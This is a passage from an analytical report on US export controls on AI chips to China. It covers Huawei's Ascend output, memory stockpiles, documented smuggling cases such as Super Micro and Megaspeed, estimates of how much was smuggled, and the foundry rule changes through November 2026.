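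Part of the disagreement is real, though. Patel and colleagues call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark", and they expected SMIC alone to produce dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025. McGuire trusts the official figure more because he thinks the government probably had good reasons for publishing it. In ChinaTalk's interview, he also cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026, which implies 300,000 in 2025.

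McGuire argues that American chip companies exaggerate Huawei's production to win permission to export, while officials who defend the controls look better if production is low. Total shipments seem more likely to have been around 800,000 than 200,000, because Huawei had the dies and could get memory for them. But having the parts doesn't prove that Huawei assembled them, and public evidence isn't enough to determine how many of the dies came from SMIC.

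### Memory sets a ceiling

Huawei could not use the dies without high-bandwidth memory. Each logic die needs four stacks, so a 910B needs four and a 910C, which has two dies, needs eight. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers acquired 13 million foreign stacks, most of them shortly before American controls on this memory took effect at the end of 2024. That is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

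The same 13 million stacks would serve 3.25 million dies, slightly more than the 2.9 million TSMC had made. But not all of the stacks went to Huawei, and Epoch AI assumes that it got 80 percent, or 10.4 million, enough for 2.6 million dies. If that is right, Huawei had too little memory even for the TSMC dies, and every die SMIC added made the shortage worse.

A shortage of memory was already limiting production in 2025. Patel and colleagues calculate that with enough memory for all its dies, Huawei could have built 1.175 million accelerators that year instead of 805,000. They also point out that in trade talks, China asked Washington to relax the controls on memory but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. A higher yield at SMIC would have done little to raise Huawei's output in the short term.

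### What did Huawei have left for 2026?

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026 and Huawei's production to fall that year for lack of memory. Epoch AI instead estimates that production will nearly double, to 1.5 million accelerators, mainly because half of them don't need high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's new Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950DT uses high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, but the 950PR appears to use a slower type, similar to phone memory, that Chinese companies can make in large quantities.

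The first three columns below follow Epoch AI's estimate. The last counts a 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as 0.79.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

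Huawei would produce a total of 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. That is also less than the 1.15 million H100-equivalents that the 2.9 million diverted dies would nominally provide.

Much of even this output depends on old stock. The 910Cs, which make up 29 percent of the units but 39 percent of the computing power, use memory that Huawei stockpiled earlier. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out by the end of 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could have made only about 240,000 accelerators of the better kind.

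Epoch AI's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI took half of its total, the 750,000 950PRs, from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI also calls its estimate of smuggled memory "highly uncertain and speculative". Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's range, though, Huawei would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's output. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand.

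The 950 is less powerful on paper than its predecessor, the 910C. Both have two logic dies, but the 950's are only about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 for the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller because it now depends much more on SMIC, where large dies fail too often. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes the same approach, joining small dies with advanced packaging, as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields.

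The gain is considerable. If 20 percent of the 665-square-millimetre dies work, the simple defect model predicts 38 percent for the smaller ones, and a wafer holds about 143 of them instead of 80. SMIC would get 54 good dies from a wafer instead of 16, enough for 27 accelerators instead of 8. Although each 950 is slower, a wafer would provide about twice as much computing power. (The 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which may well have more defects, so the actual gain could be smaller.)

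McGuire sees the 950's lower performance as a possible sign that TSMC made the vast majority, perhaps all, of the 910B and 910C dies. That would explain why Huawei chose such a large die and abandoned it after TSMC stopped deliveries. But if Huawei was already getting many of its dies from SMIC and losing four out of five to defects, it would also have had reason to make them smaller.

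## What evidence reveals smuggled accelerators, memory and chipmaking tools?

A teardown revealed that TSMC had made the dies in Huawei's accelerators, but a teardown cannot show that an Nvidia accelerator, a stack of Samsung memory or a Japanese etching machine was smuggled. The makers of these goods are already known, and only the goods' location or buyer can make them unlawful. Evidence of smuggling has to come from paperwork, people who took part, or chips that transmit their location.

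### Invoices, customs records and sellers

An Nvidia chip found in China is weak evidence of smuggling unless its model and date of sale are known. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 there until October 2023, and it later designed the H20 to comply with the tightened rules. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government required a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of how much computing power smugglers have moved into China. The H100 and the newer B200 were never legally sold in China.

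Chinese records can name restricted models openly because selling them is not illegal in China. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain only about 440 chips.

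Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices, found through tax records, showing that the company Sharetronic sold about 300 servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. It is unclear which chips the servers contained, but every chip available for those models fell under the American controls. The supplier is also unknown. The invoices are therefore good evidence that restricted servers were in China, but they do little to identify who broke the law to get them there.

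Customs records don't help if the first sale takes place inside the United States. The Wire China reports that a buyer named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million through the company Hao Global. Lenovo calls this "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who falsified their identity and paperwork. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case, the number that apparently reached China, according to the plea agreement. Counting the original order would have overstated the smuggling about fourfold.

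Some plots deliver nothing. In another 2026 case, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

Sellers are easier to find because they need customers. Epoch AI cites two newspaper investigations. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25, as it reported in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Advertisements are weak evidence of volume, since several brokers may be offering the same servers and some may have none. The *Financial Times* had stronger evidence for its estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025. It drew on sales contracts, company documents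 and people with direct knowledge, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

### The dummy servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men tied to Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker and "fixer".

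Prosecutors allege that the men arranged for a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro shipped many of the servers from the United States to Taiwan and then on to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Forged documents presented Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors give a firm figure for only part of the traffic, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, but they believe that most of what Company-1 ordered went to China, according to passages of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes.

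When Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly already moved the real servers out and filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Some of these replicas were on display again when the Commerce Department inspected. Surveillance cameras had filmed Sun and another broker preparing them, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

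An inspector who counted the machines and read the stickers could have found exactly the inventory that Company-1 had declared. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works. Tom's Hardware reports that some smugglers have removed the accelerators from real servers after an inspection, which such a test would not catch.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw knew.

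The public learned of the case about two years after the purchases began. The government knew earlier. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment. The messages and camera footage that prosecutors now cite must be much stronger evidence than whatever first raised suspicion. At that stage, it would have been easy to wrongly accuse Super Micro itself of the smuggling, because its name was on the servers. Prosecutors say the scheme deceived the company's compliance staff.

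Officials can also be unsure which chips a server contains. Fortune (2025) reported that when Singapore was investigating a suspected fraud involving servers in early 2025, its minister K. Shanmugam said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips".

### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, worth $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. American officials noticed a similar gap between the company's imports and the capacity of its known data centres, according to Tom's Hardware.

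The gap of 50,000 accelerators justified an investigation, but the missing chips were not necessarily smuggled. Some could have been in transit, in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Chinese customers' use of Megaspeed's computers would not have been suspicious in itself, because American rules generally allow them to rent chips that stay abroad. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

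American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited the company with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia stopped supplying the company that June, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records.

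BIS moved to add Megaspeed to the Entity List only in November 2026. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four government departments had wanted this for months. BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and its affiliates were or would become involved in diversion, which is less than an accusation. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had previously denied wrongdoing.

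On 8 December, prosecutors extended the Super Micro case by charging a Chinese national, Shuwei Shao, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang, financing purchases of servers for Megaspeed and its customers, and coordinating the servers' shipment to China, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). About two years passed between an official inquiry and the public charge.

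Nvidia's assurances about smuggling had been unreliable. In 2025 the company told the *Financial Times* that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", PC Gamer reported. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to server makers, in which case Nvidia's own sales records would not reveal it.

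### How many accelerators did smugglers move?

Epoch AI's central estimate is that China had received 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled computing power by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines a calculation based on known cases of diversion with one based on the Chinese market for banned chips.

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) account for nine-tenths of this. Epoch AI first reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks comes to light, which it puts at 25 percent, so each remaining chip counts as four. But the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The resulting median estimate is 530,000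 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose its figure partly by analogy with the rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). The argument for a fairly high rate, that investigators who catch a repeat offender usually learn about the earlier shipments too, is reasonable but hardly narrows the range.

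The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This produces a higher median of 700,000 and an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two calculations by averaging random draws from both, which narrows the range. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the calculations' errors are independent, but they share several cases.

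Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (CNAS 2025), and ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. The figures in the table are from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
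| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or similar models, each counted as roughly two and a half H100s.

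The December charges may also affect the total. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate companies with different suppliers. If some of the servers in the Super Micro case were bound for Megaspeed or its customers, the two largest entries could partly overlap. At a detection rate of 25 percent, every 10,000 H100-equivalents counted twice would raise the estimate based on known cases by as much as 40,000.

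The TSMC dies that Huawei apparently got in one diverted order through Sophgo may have mattered about as much as all the smuggled Nvidia accelerators combined. On paper, the dies were equivalent to 860,000 to 1.15 million H100s, depending on packaging losses.

### Could a chip report its own location?

Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres from the server. A slow or missing reply does not prove smuggling, because a congested network also causes delays and a chip in a crate does not reply. Once the chips are running, such a check could reveal a discrepancy far sooner than the two years it took in the Super Micro case. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence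 to help verify where its chips are, but that some customers or countries might not accept it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek said that it had trained its models on H800s, but sceptics suspected that it had also used smuggled H100s. The H800s were a plausible explanation, because they could lawfully be sold to China for about a year, during which Nvidia's sales there exceeded $9 billion, as Allen told Congress. DeepSeek's statement could not settle the matter, because acknowledging the use of H100s would have meant admitting to a breach of American law. The models could not settle it either, because a finished model does not show which hardware trained it. Purchase records, serial numbers or a visit to the data centre could have answered the question, but no such evidence was public.

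### Memory before and after the deadline

BIS announced controls on advanced high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, which is more than half of all the foreign stacks they think China obtained and enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators. Samsung had largely failed to sell this memory to Western accelerator makers, so it had reason to sell to Chinese ones. Chinese buyers also had months to prepare, because the American government and the press had signalled the controls in advance.

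The December rule did not forbid these sales, so the rush did not evade it, though it greatly weakened the rule's effect. Some of the sales may still have breached the August 2020 rule on Huawei, which also covers memory. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. If so, those customers may have broken the August 2020 rule, and so may Samsung if it knew where the memory was going.

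Some Samsung memory continued to reach China after the deadline, inside other chip packages. Analysts at SemiAnalysis noticed a jump in a distributor's revenue. They disclosed the scheme privately in late January 2025, about a month after the controls took full effect, and published their findings later. The distributor's revenue then returned to normal, and Patel and colleagues believe this channel has closed. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm working partly from company accounts, was much faster than the criminal investigations of server smuggling.

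The same method could easily produce a false accusation. A distributor's revenue may jump because prices rise or a large new customer places an order, and it may fall again when that order is filled. To rule out these explanations, investigators would need to know what was in the packages, who bought them and whether the contents worked as the product they were sold as.

As with processors, the manufacturing date can help show whether memory was smuggled. A controlled stack made in 2025 cannot have come from the rush of December 2024, but an older one could have arrived before or after the deadline.

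### Who bought the chipmaking tools?

Huawei has become a major buyer of chipmaking tools since the broad controls of 2022. Patel and colleagues estimate that it bought almost none that year but spent $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. They believe that Huawei owns and runs several new factories, and that it created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Huawei buys some equipment for production and some to take apart.

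Huawei was on the Entity List throughout, but some of the factories and companies around it were not. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies, which, like Sophgo, might pass a simple name check.

Differences between countries' export controls leave further gaps. The United States routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its rules on equipment, because their governments set their own. According to Patel and colleagues, those governments often take six months to match a new American control, and sometimes never do. Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of machines. Many important suppliers now get well over 40 percent of their revenue from China. Japan and the Netherlands also have no equivalent of the American rules on re-export, so a restricted machine may be able to reach China through a third country.

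Buying before a rule takes effect is not evasion either. The memory maker CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, but it still hadn't been added by September 2025.

Suppose a Japanese company sells an etching machine to an unlisted Chinese firm with ties to Huawei. The sale is lawful in Japan if Japan does not control exports of the machine. It could still break American law if the American rules on foreign-made goods cover the machine and the seller knew it was for Huawei. If the buyer later moves the machine to a restricted factory, the buyer may be in breach even though the seller did nothing wrong. The customs record of the original sale would look the same in each case.

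Analysts can therefore detect a surge in purchases much sooner than a violation. Suppliers report their sales to China in their accounts, and SemiAnalysis had described Huawei's factory network by autumn 2024, within about two years of its first large purchases. By contrast, BIS penalised Applied Materials more than three years after its illegal shipments to SMIC.

Counting everything that Huawei's associates bought as smuggled would be an easy mistake. Patel and colleagues describe the "possible diversion" of more than $30 billion worth of imported equipment, but they have not proved that it was diverted. Even a machine capable of making 7nm chips may be in China legally. According to Patel and colleagues, the rules still allowed the sale of ASML's 1980-series lithography machines to China in 2025, even to certain SMIC plants.

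## Did the two episodes show that export controls had failed, and how were the rules changed?

People on every side of the export-control debate have cited the Mate 60 Pro and the Ascend accelerators, but the two products involved different controls. SMIC made the phone's processor with foreign machines, so the phone is evidence about the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. TSMC made the accelerators' dies for what seems to have been a front company, so they are evidence about the restrictions on foundry sales. People who judge the controls as a whole usually rely on only one of the two cases.

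### Did the controls push China into making its own chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in May 2025 that the export controls had been a failure. He argued that they had made American companies lose customers in China and had given Chinese competitors the energy and state support to develop faster. Huang has an interest in this view because Nvidia wants to sell to China, but good evidence supports part of it. Huawei has become a major buyer of chipmaking tools since the 2022 controls, and SMIC has progressed from N+2 to N+3 without EUV machines.

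It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. SMIC was already developing N+2 in early 2020, months before the United States put the company on the Entity List. But Huawei had been on the list since May 2019, and its need for a Chinese supplier may have given SMIC a reason to hurry.

Many Chinese companies with a choice of foundry have not chosen Chinese ones, which suggests that the controls had not made China self-reliant. Huawei was getting Ascend dies from TSMC while SMIC was making 7nm chips for its phones. Some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7nm process in November 2026, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC has now stopped many of those orders, which will allow a better test of Huang's view. He will look right if the designers move to SMIC and soon ship as many comparable chips as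 before. Delays or worse products would mean that China still depended on foreign foundries.

Controls can also slow China down now and strengthen its chip industry later, so much of the disagreement is about which years matter most. Someone who expects the next two or three years of AI development to be decisive has less reason to worry about a Chinese toolmaker that becomes competitive in 2035.

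### Did they come too late?

CSIS and SemiAnalysis both think that controls can work but that the United States introduced them slowly and left large gaps. Their best evidence is what Chinese companies bought legally, such as SMIC's American tools and the Samsung memory that reached China just before the December 2024 deadline.

This view implies that Huawei's output should have grown more slowly after it lost TSMC and most foreign memory. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's production nearly doubled, but half of the accelerators use a slower kind of memory. The number with high-bandwidth memory fell slightly, from about 805,000 in 2025 to 750,000.

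Computing power also grew more slowly than the number of units. The accelerators that Patel and colleagues counted for 2025 equal about 580,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's total for 2026 is 880,000, about 50% more. Huawei worked around the memory shortage but had to accept weaker products. That fits the view that the leaks mattered, but it also shows that Patel and colleagues, who had expected production to fall, underestimated how well Huawei would adapt.

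### What does the gap in output prove?

Chris McGuire argues that the controls are working, citing how little computing power Huawei produces compared with Nvidia. Gina Raimondo made a similar argument when she played down the Mate 60 Pro's processor. She turned out to be wrong about phones, but large accelerator dies have proved much harder to make in quantity.

The gap alone doesn't show that the controls caused it, because Nvidia was far ahead of Huawei before the controls began. Huawei's history is better evidence. Five years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei was using SMIC's N+3 process, which still falls well short of the one TSMC used for Huawei's phone chips in 2020. Without the controls, Huawei would presumably have moved to newer TSMC processes, as TSMC's other large customers did.

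McGuire's position would be hard to defend if Huawei began to catch up using only Chinese dies and memory. It would also be weaker if Chinese AI companies could get enough computing power from other sources, since the gap is in what China makes, not what it can use. The second problem has been more serious so far. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies could also lawfully rent restricted chips in other countries until November 2026.

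### Was the American alarm a misjudgement?

Chinese state media presented the Mate 60 Pro as a defeat for Washington and treated the alarm there as a sign that Americans had misjudged China. CSIS, which supports export controls, partly agreed, and found American officials' surprise harder to explain than the chip.

American and other outside observers sometimes underestimated China's chipmaking and sometimes overestimated it. SMIC exceeded some forecasts by making 7nm phone chips for years and then getting past the supposed "hard stop". But outsiders also wrongly credited SMIC with the Ascend 910B dies that TSMC had made, and SemiAnalysis expected N+3 to be denser than it was. The TSMC dies also weaken the state media's claim that the Chinese industry no longer needed foreign suppliers.

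The evidence best supports the view of CSIS and SemiAnalysis. The controls took away Huawei's access to the best factories, and that loss still limits the company. They did not stop SMIC from reaching 7nm, because SMIC had bought most of the necessary machines before the strict rules began, and they did not stop TSMC from supplying Huawei through an intermediary. Washington could fix only the second problem by requiring more of foundries.

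### The first changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its rules on 25 October 2023, less than two months after the Mate 60 Pro's launch. According to its later *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau had learned that some chips just outside the 2022 limits were almost as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. It therefore widened the definition of a controlled chip and extended the licence requirement to more countries. It also added 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing such chips to the Entity List.

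The new definition relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip needed a licence for China if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a lower TPP if it packed enough performance into a small area. Each of the two dies in an Ascend 910C contributes a TPP of about 6,200. An accelerator built around this die would therefore have needed a licence for any Chinese customer, whether or not TSMC knew Huawei was involved.

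But a foundry cannot determine a chip's TPP directly from the wafer, so BIS added a warning sign, known as Red Flag 19, for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that saw both had to investigate, even if the customer insisted that the chip was below the limit.

Huawei's die may have had just few enough transistors to avoid this warning, which had a threshold of 50 billion. If its transistors were packed as closely as those in Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made at 7nm, it had about 44 billion. At the maximum density usually given for such a process, about 89 million per square millimetre, it would have had 59 billion. TSMC also appears to have shipped the dies without memory attached. BIS later acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit, and that a customer could order a die just below the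 threshold and have another company build it into something more powerful.

The December 2024 rules came closer to addressing what SMIC had done. BIS added controls on chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory and the keys that unlock certain software. It also widened the foreign direct product rule to cover more equipment made outside the United States.

### How the foundry rule works

BIS published the foundry due diligence rule on 16 January 2025, the day Sophgo's Entity List designation took effect. Foundries had to comply from 31 January.

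BIS wrote that foundries could not always tell what they were making. Their contracts might forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, and even with the file, a chip's performance can be hard to work out. This supports part of TSMC's defence. BIS decided to rely on facts that are easier to check. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can ask the packager how many transistors the finished product contains.

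A foundry must presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip meant for data centres if it is made at 16 or 14nm or below, or has non-planar transistors such as the finned ones in Huawei's chips. This applies even to phone processors. Under the rule as first published, the foundry needed a licence to ship such a chip anywhere in the world unless it could overcome the presumption.

One way is for a trusted designer to attest that the chip's performance is below the limit, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. BIS named 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there cannot join the list, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

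Designers that are not on the list can be "authorised" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no Chinese parent. They must give the foundry information about themselves, which it reports to BIS each quarter along with the names and quantities of the chips it has sold them. The foundry must also complete a questionnaire about the customer. Some of the questions, such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much, would have been useful in other diversion cases.

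BIS intended this easier status to be temporary. Under the original timetable, a designer would be authorised after 13 April 2026 only if it had applied for approval, and its authorisation would end 180 days after it applied.

If the designer is not trusted, the foundry can vouch for the chip by counting its transistors, provided it packages the chip itself outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Otherwise, one of 24 approved packaging companies can do the count. The finished package normally has to contain fewer than 30 billion transistors, according to the Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Because the limit applies to the whole package, a customer cannot avoid it by splitting an accelerator's logic between two dies and joining them afterwards.

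### Would it have stopped Sophgo's order?

Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have been an approved or authorised designer. Its dies were apparently packaged in China, so neither TSMC nor an approved packager could have vouched for the finished product. Even the lower estimate of the transistor count, 44 billion, is also well above the 30 billion limit. TSMC would therefore have had to apply for a licence.

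The January 2025 rule shifts the burden of proof from BIS to the foundry. Under the August 2020 rule, BIS has to show what a foundry knew or deliberately ignored. The new rule requires the foundry to have a reason to treat a chip as harmless before shipping it. If it ships the chip with neither a valid attestation nor a licence, it has broken the rule, and BIS doesn't need to find out what anyone there suspected about Huawei.

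Honest customers bear some of the burden, since a small designer with a harmless chip must now find someone to vouch for it. The system still depends on people telling the truth. A front company in Taiwan or Europe that concealed its Chinese owner could have claimed authorised status, and an approved packager could attest to a false number. But such a scheme needs more people to lie, and BIS can compare the quarterly reports with chips that turn up later.

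The rule would have made little difference to the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC appears to have already needed a licence to make the phone's chip for Huawei, and it made the chip anyway.

### Why was it unclear whether the rule still applied?

BIS cast doubt on the foundry rule less than four months after it took effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025, under Donald Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

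The two rules depended on each other. The foundry rule treats an advanced die as a controlled AI chip, but the AI Diffusion Rule created the requirement to get a licence for such chips everywhere. Without it, a foundry could argue that the die needed no licence if the customer was in a country that could receive AI chips freely. China was not one of those countries, so a repeat of Sophgo's order from China would still have required a licence. It was less clear whether a foundry would have needed one to supply designers elsewhere, including any secretly working for a Chinese company.

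BIS addressed part of the problem on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap, but that Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. The guidance came only about twelve months after the May 2025 announcement, so the 18 months must be counted from something else.

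The guidance helps only if the seller can identify the parent company. In his letter to BIS, which the House Select Committee on China published on 10 August 2026, John Moolenaar warned that foundries might still think they could ship bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He wrote that many companies had already adopted the stricter interpretation, but he worried that others could cite the ambiguity in their defence if BIS tried to penalise them.

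Moolenaar proposed that BIS either issue further guidance confirming that foundries needed licences worldwide, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers.

### What changed in November 2026?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American controls can therefore still apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sends to a third country.

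The new rule also closed the routes that Chinese designers had been using. Until then, a Chinese company could get advanced chips made abroad without a licence if the foundry or an approved packager confirmed that the transistor count was low enough. According to 이, that confirmation is no longer enough for designers that are in China or certain other countries of concern, or whose ultimate parent is there. Nor is it enough for designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely.

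| Who vouches for the chip | Available to Chinese designers before 19 November 2026 | Available since then |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, if approved or authorised | No | No |
| The foundry, if it also packages the chip | Yes | No |
| An approved packaging company | Yes | No |

One account describes the aim as stopping Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. Designers from the five newly added countries can still apply for approval, but Chinese designers cannot, so a foundry generally needs a licence to make their advanced chips.

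BIS does not seem to have done everything Moolenaar asked for. Its summary of the rule describes licence requirements that depend on the destination and where the customer is headquartered, and mentions no separate worldwide requirement for foundries. A front company in a country outside the listed groups, with no visible Chinese owner, may therefore still be able to evade the controls.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that TSMC had halted affected Chinese orders at 16nm and below until customers obtained American licences. It generally limits those customers to 28nm and 40nm processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC's staff must also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, even when an order comes through an intermediary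 in Taiwan, Japan, Europe or the United States. Such checks might have exposed Sophgo's order. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new rules.

Samsung has also paused some shipments, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). The report named two Chinese customers, Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It did not establish how many chips were affected, and neither customer had lost all its supplies.

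The pauses do not mean the earlier orders were illegal. A Chinese designer could lawfully have had a smaller AI chip made at TSMC in 2025 or most of 2026 if the chip passed the transistor test. Reuters could not verify the arrangements behind the 7nm chips that Chinese AI companies were still getting.

The change also affects phones, because the presumption covers nearly every modern logic chip. Chinese companies that design their own phone processors could previously avoid the licence requirement by showing that the chips were not for AI. An industry source told the *Financial Times* that the US government would probably approve such chips, but that waiting for licences could seriously disrupt production.

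### Renting chips instead of buying them

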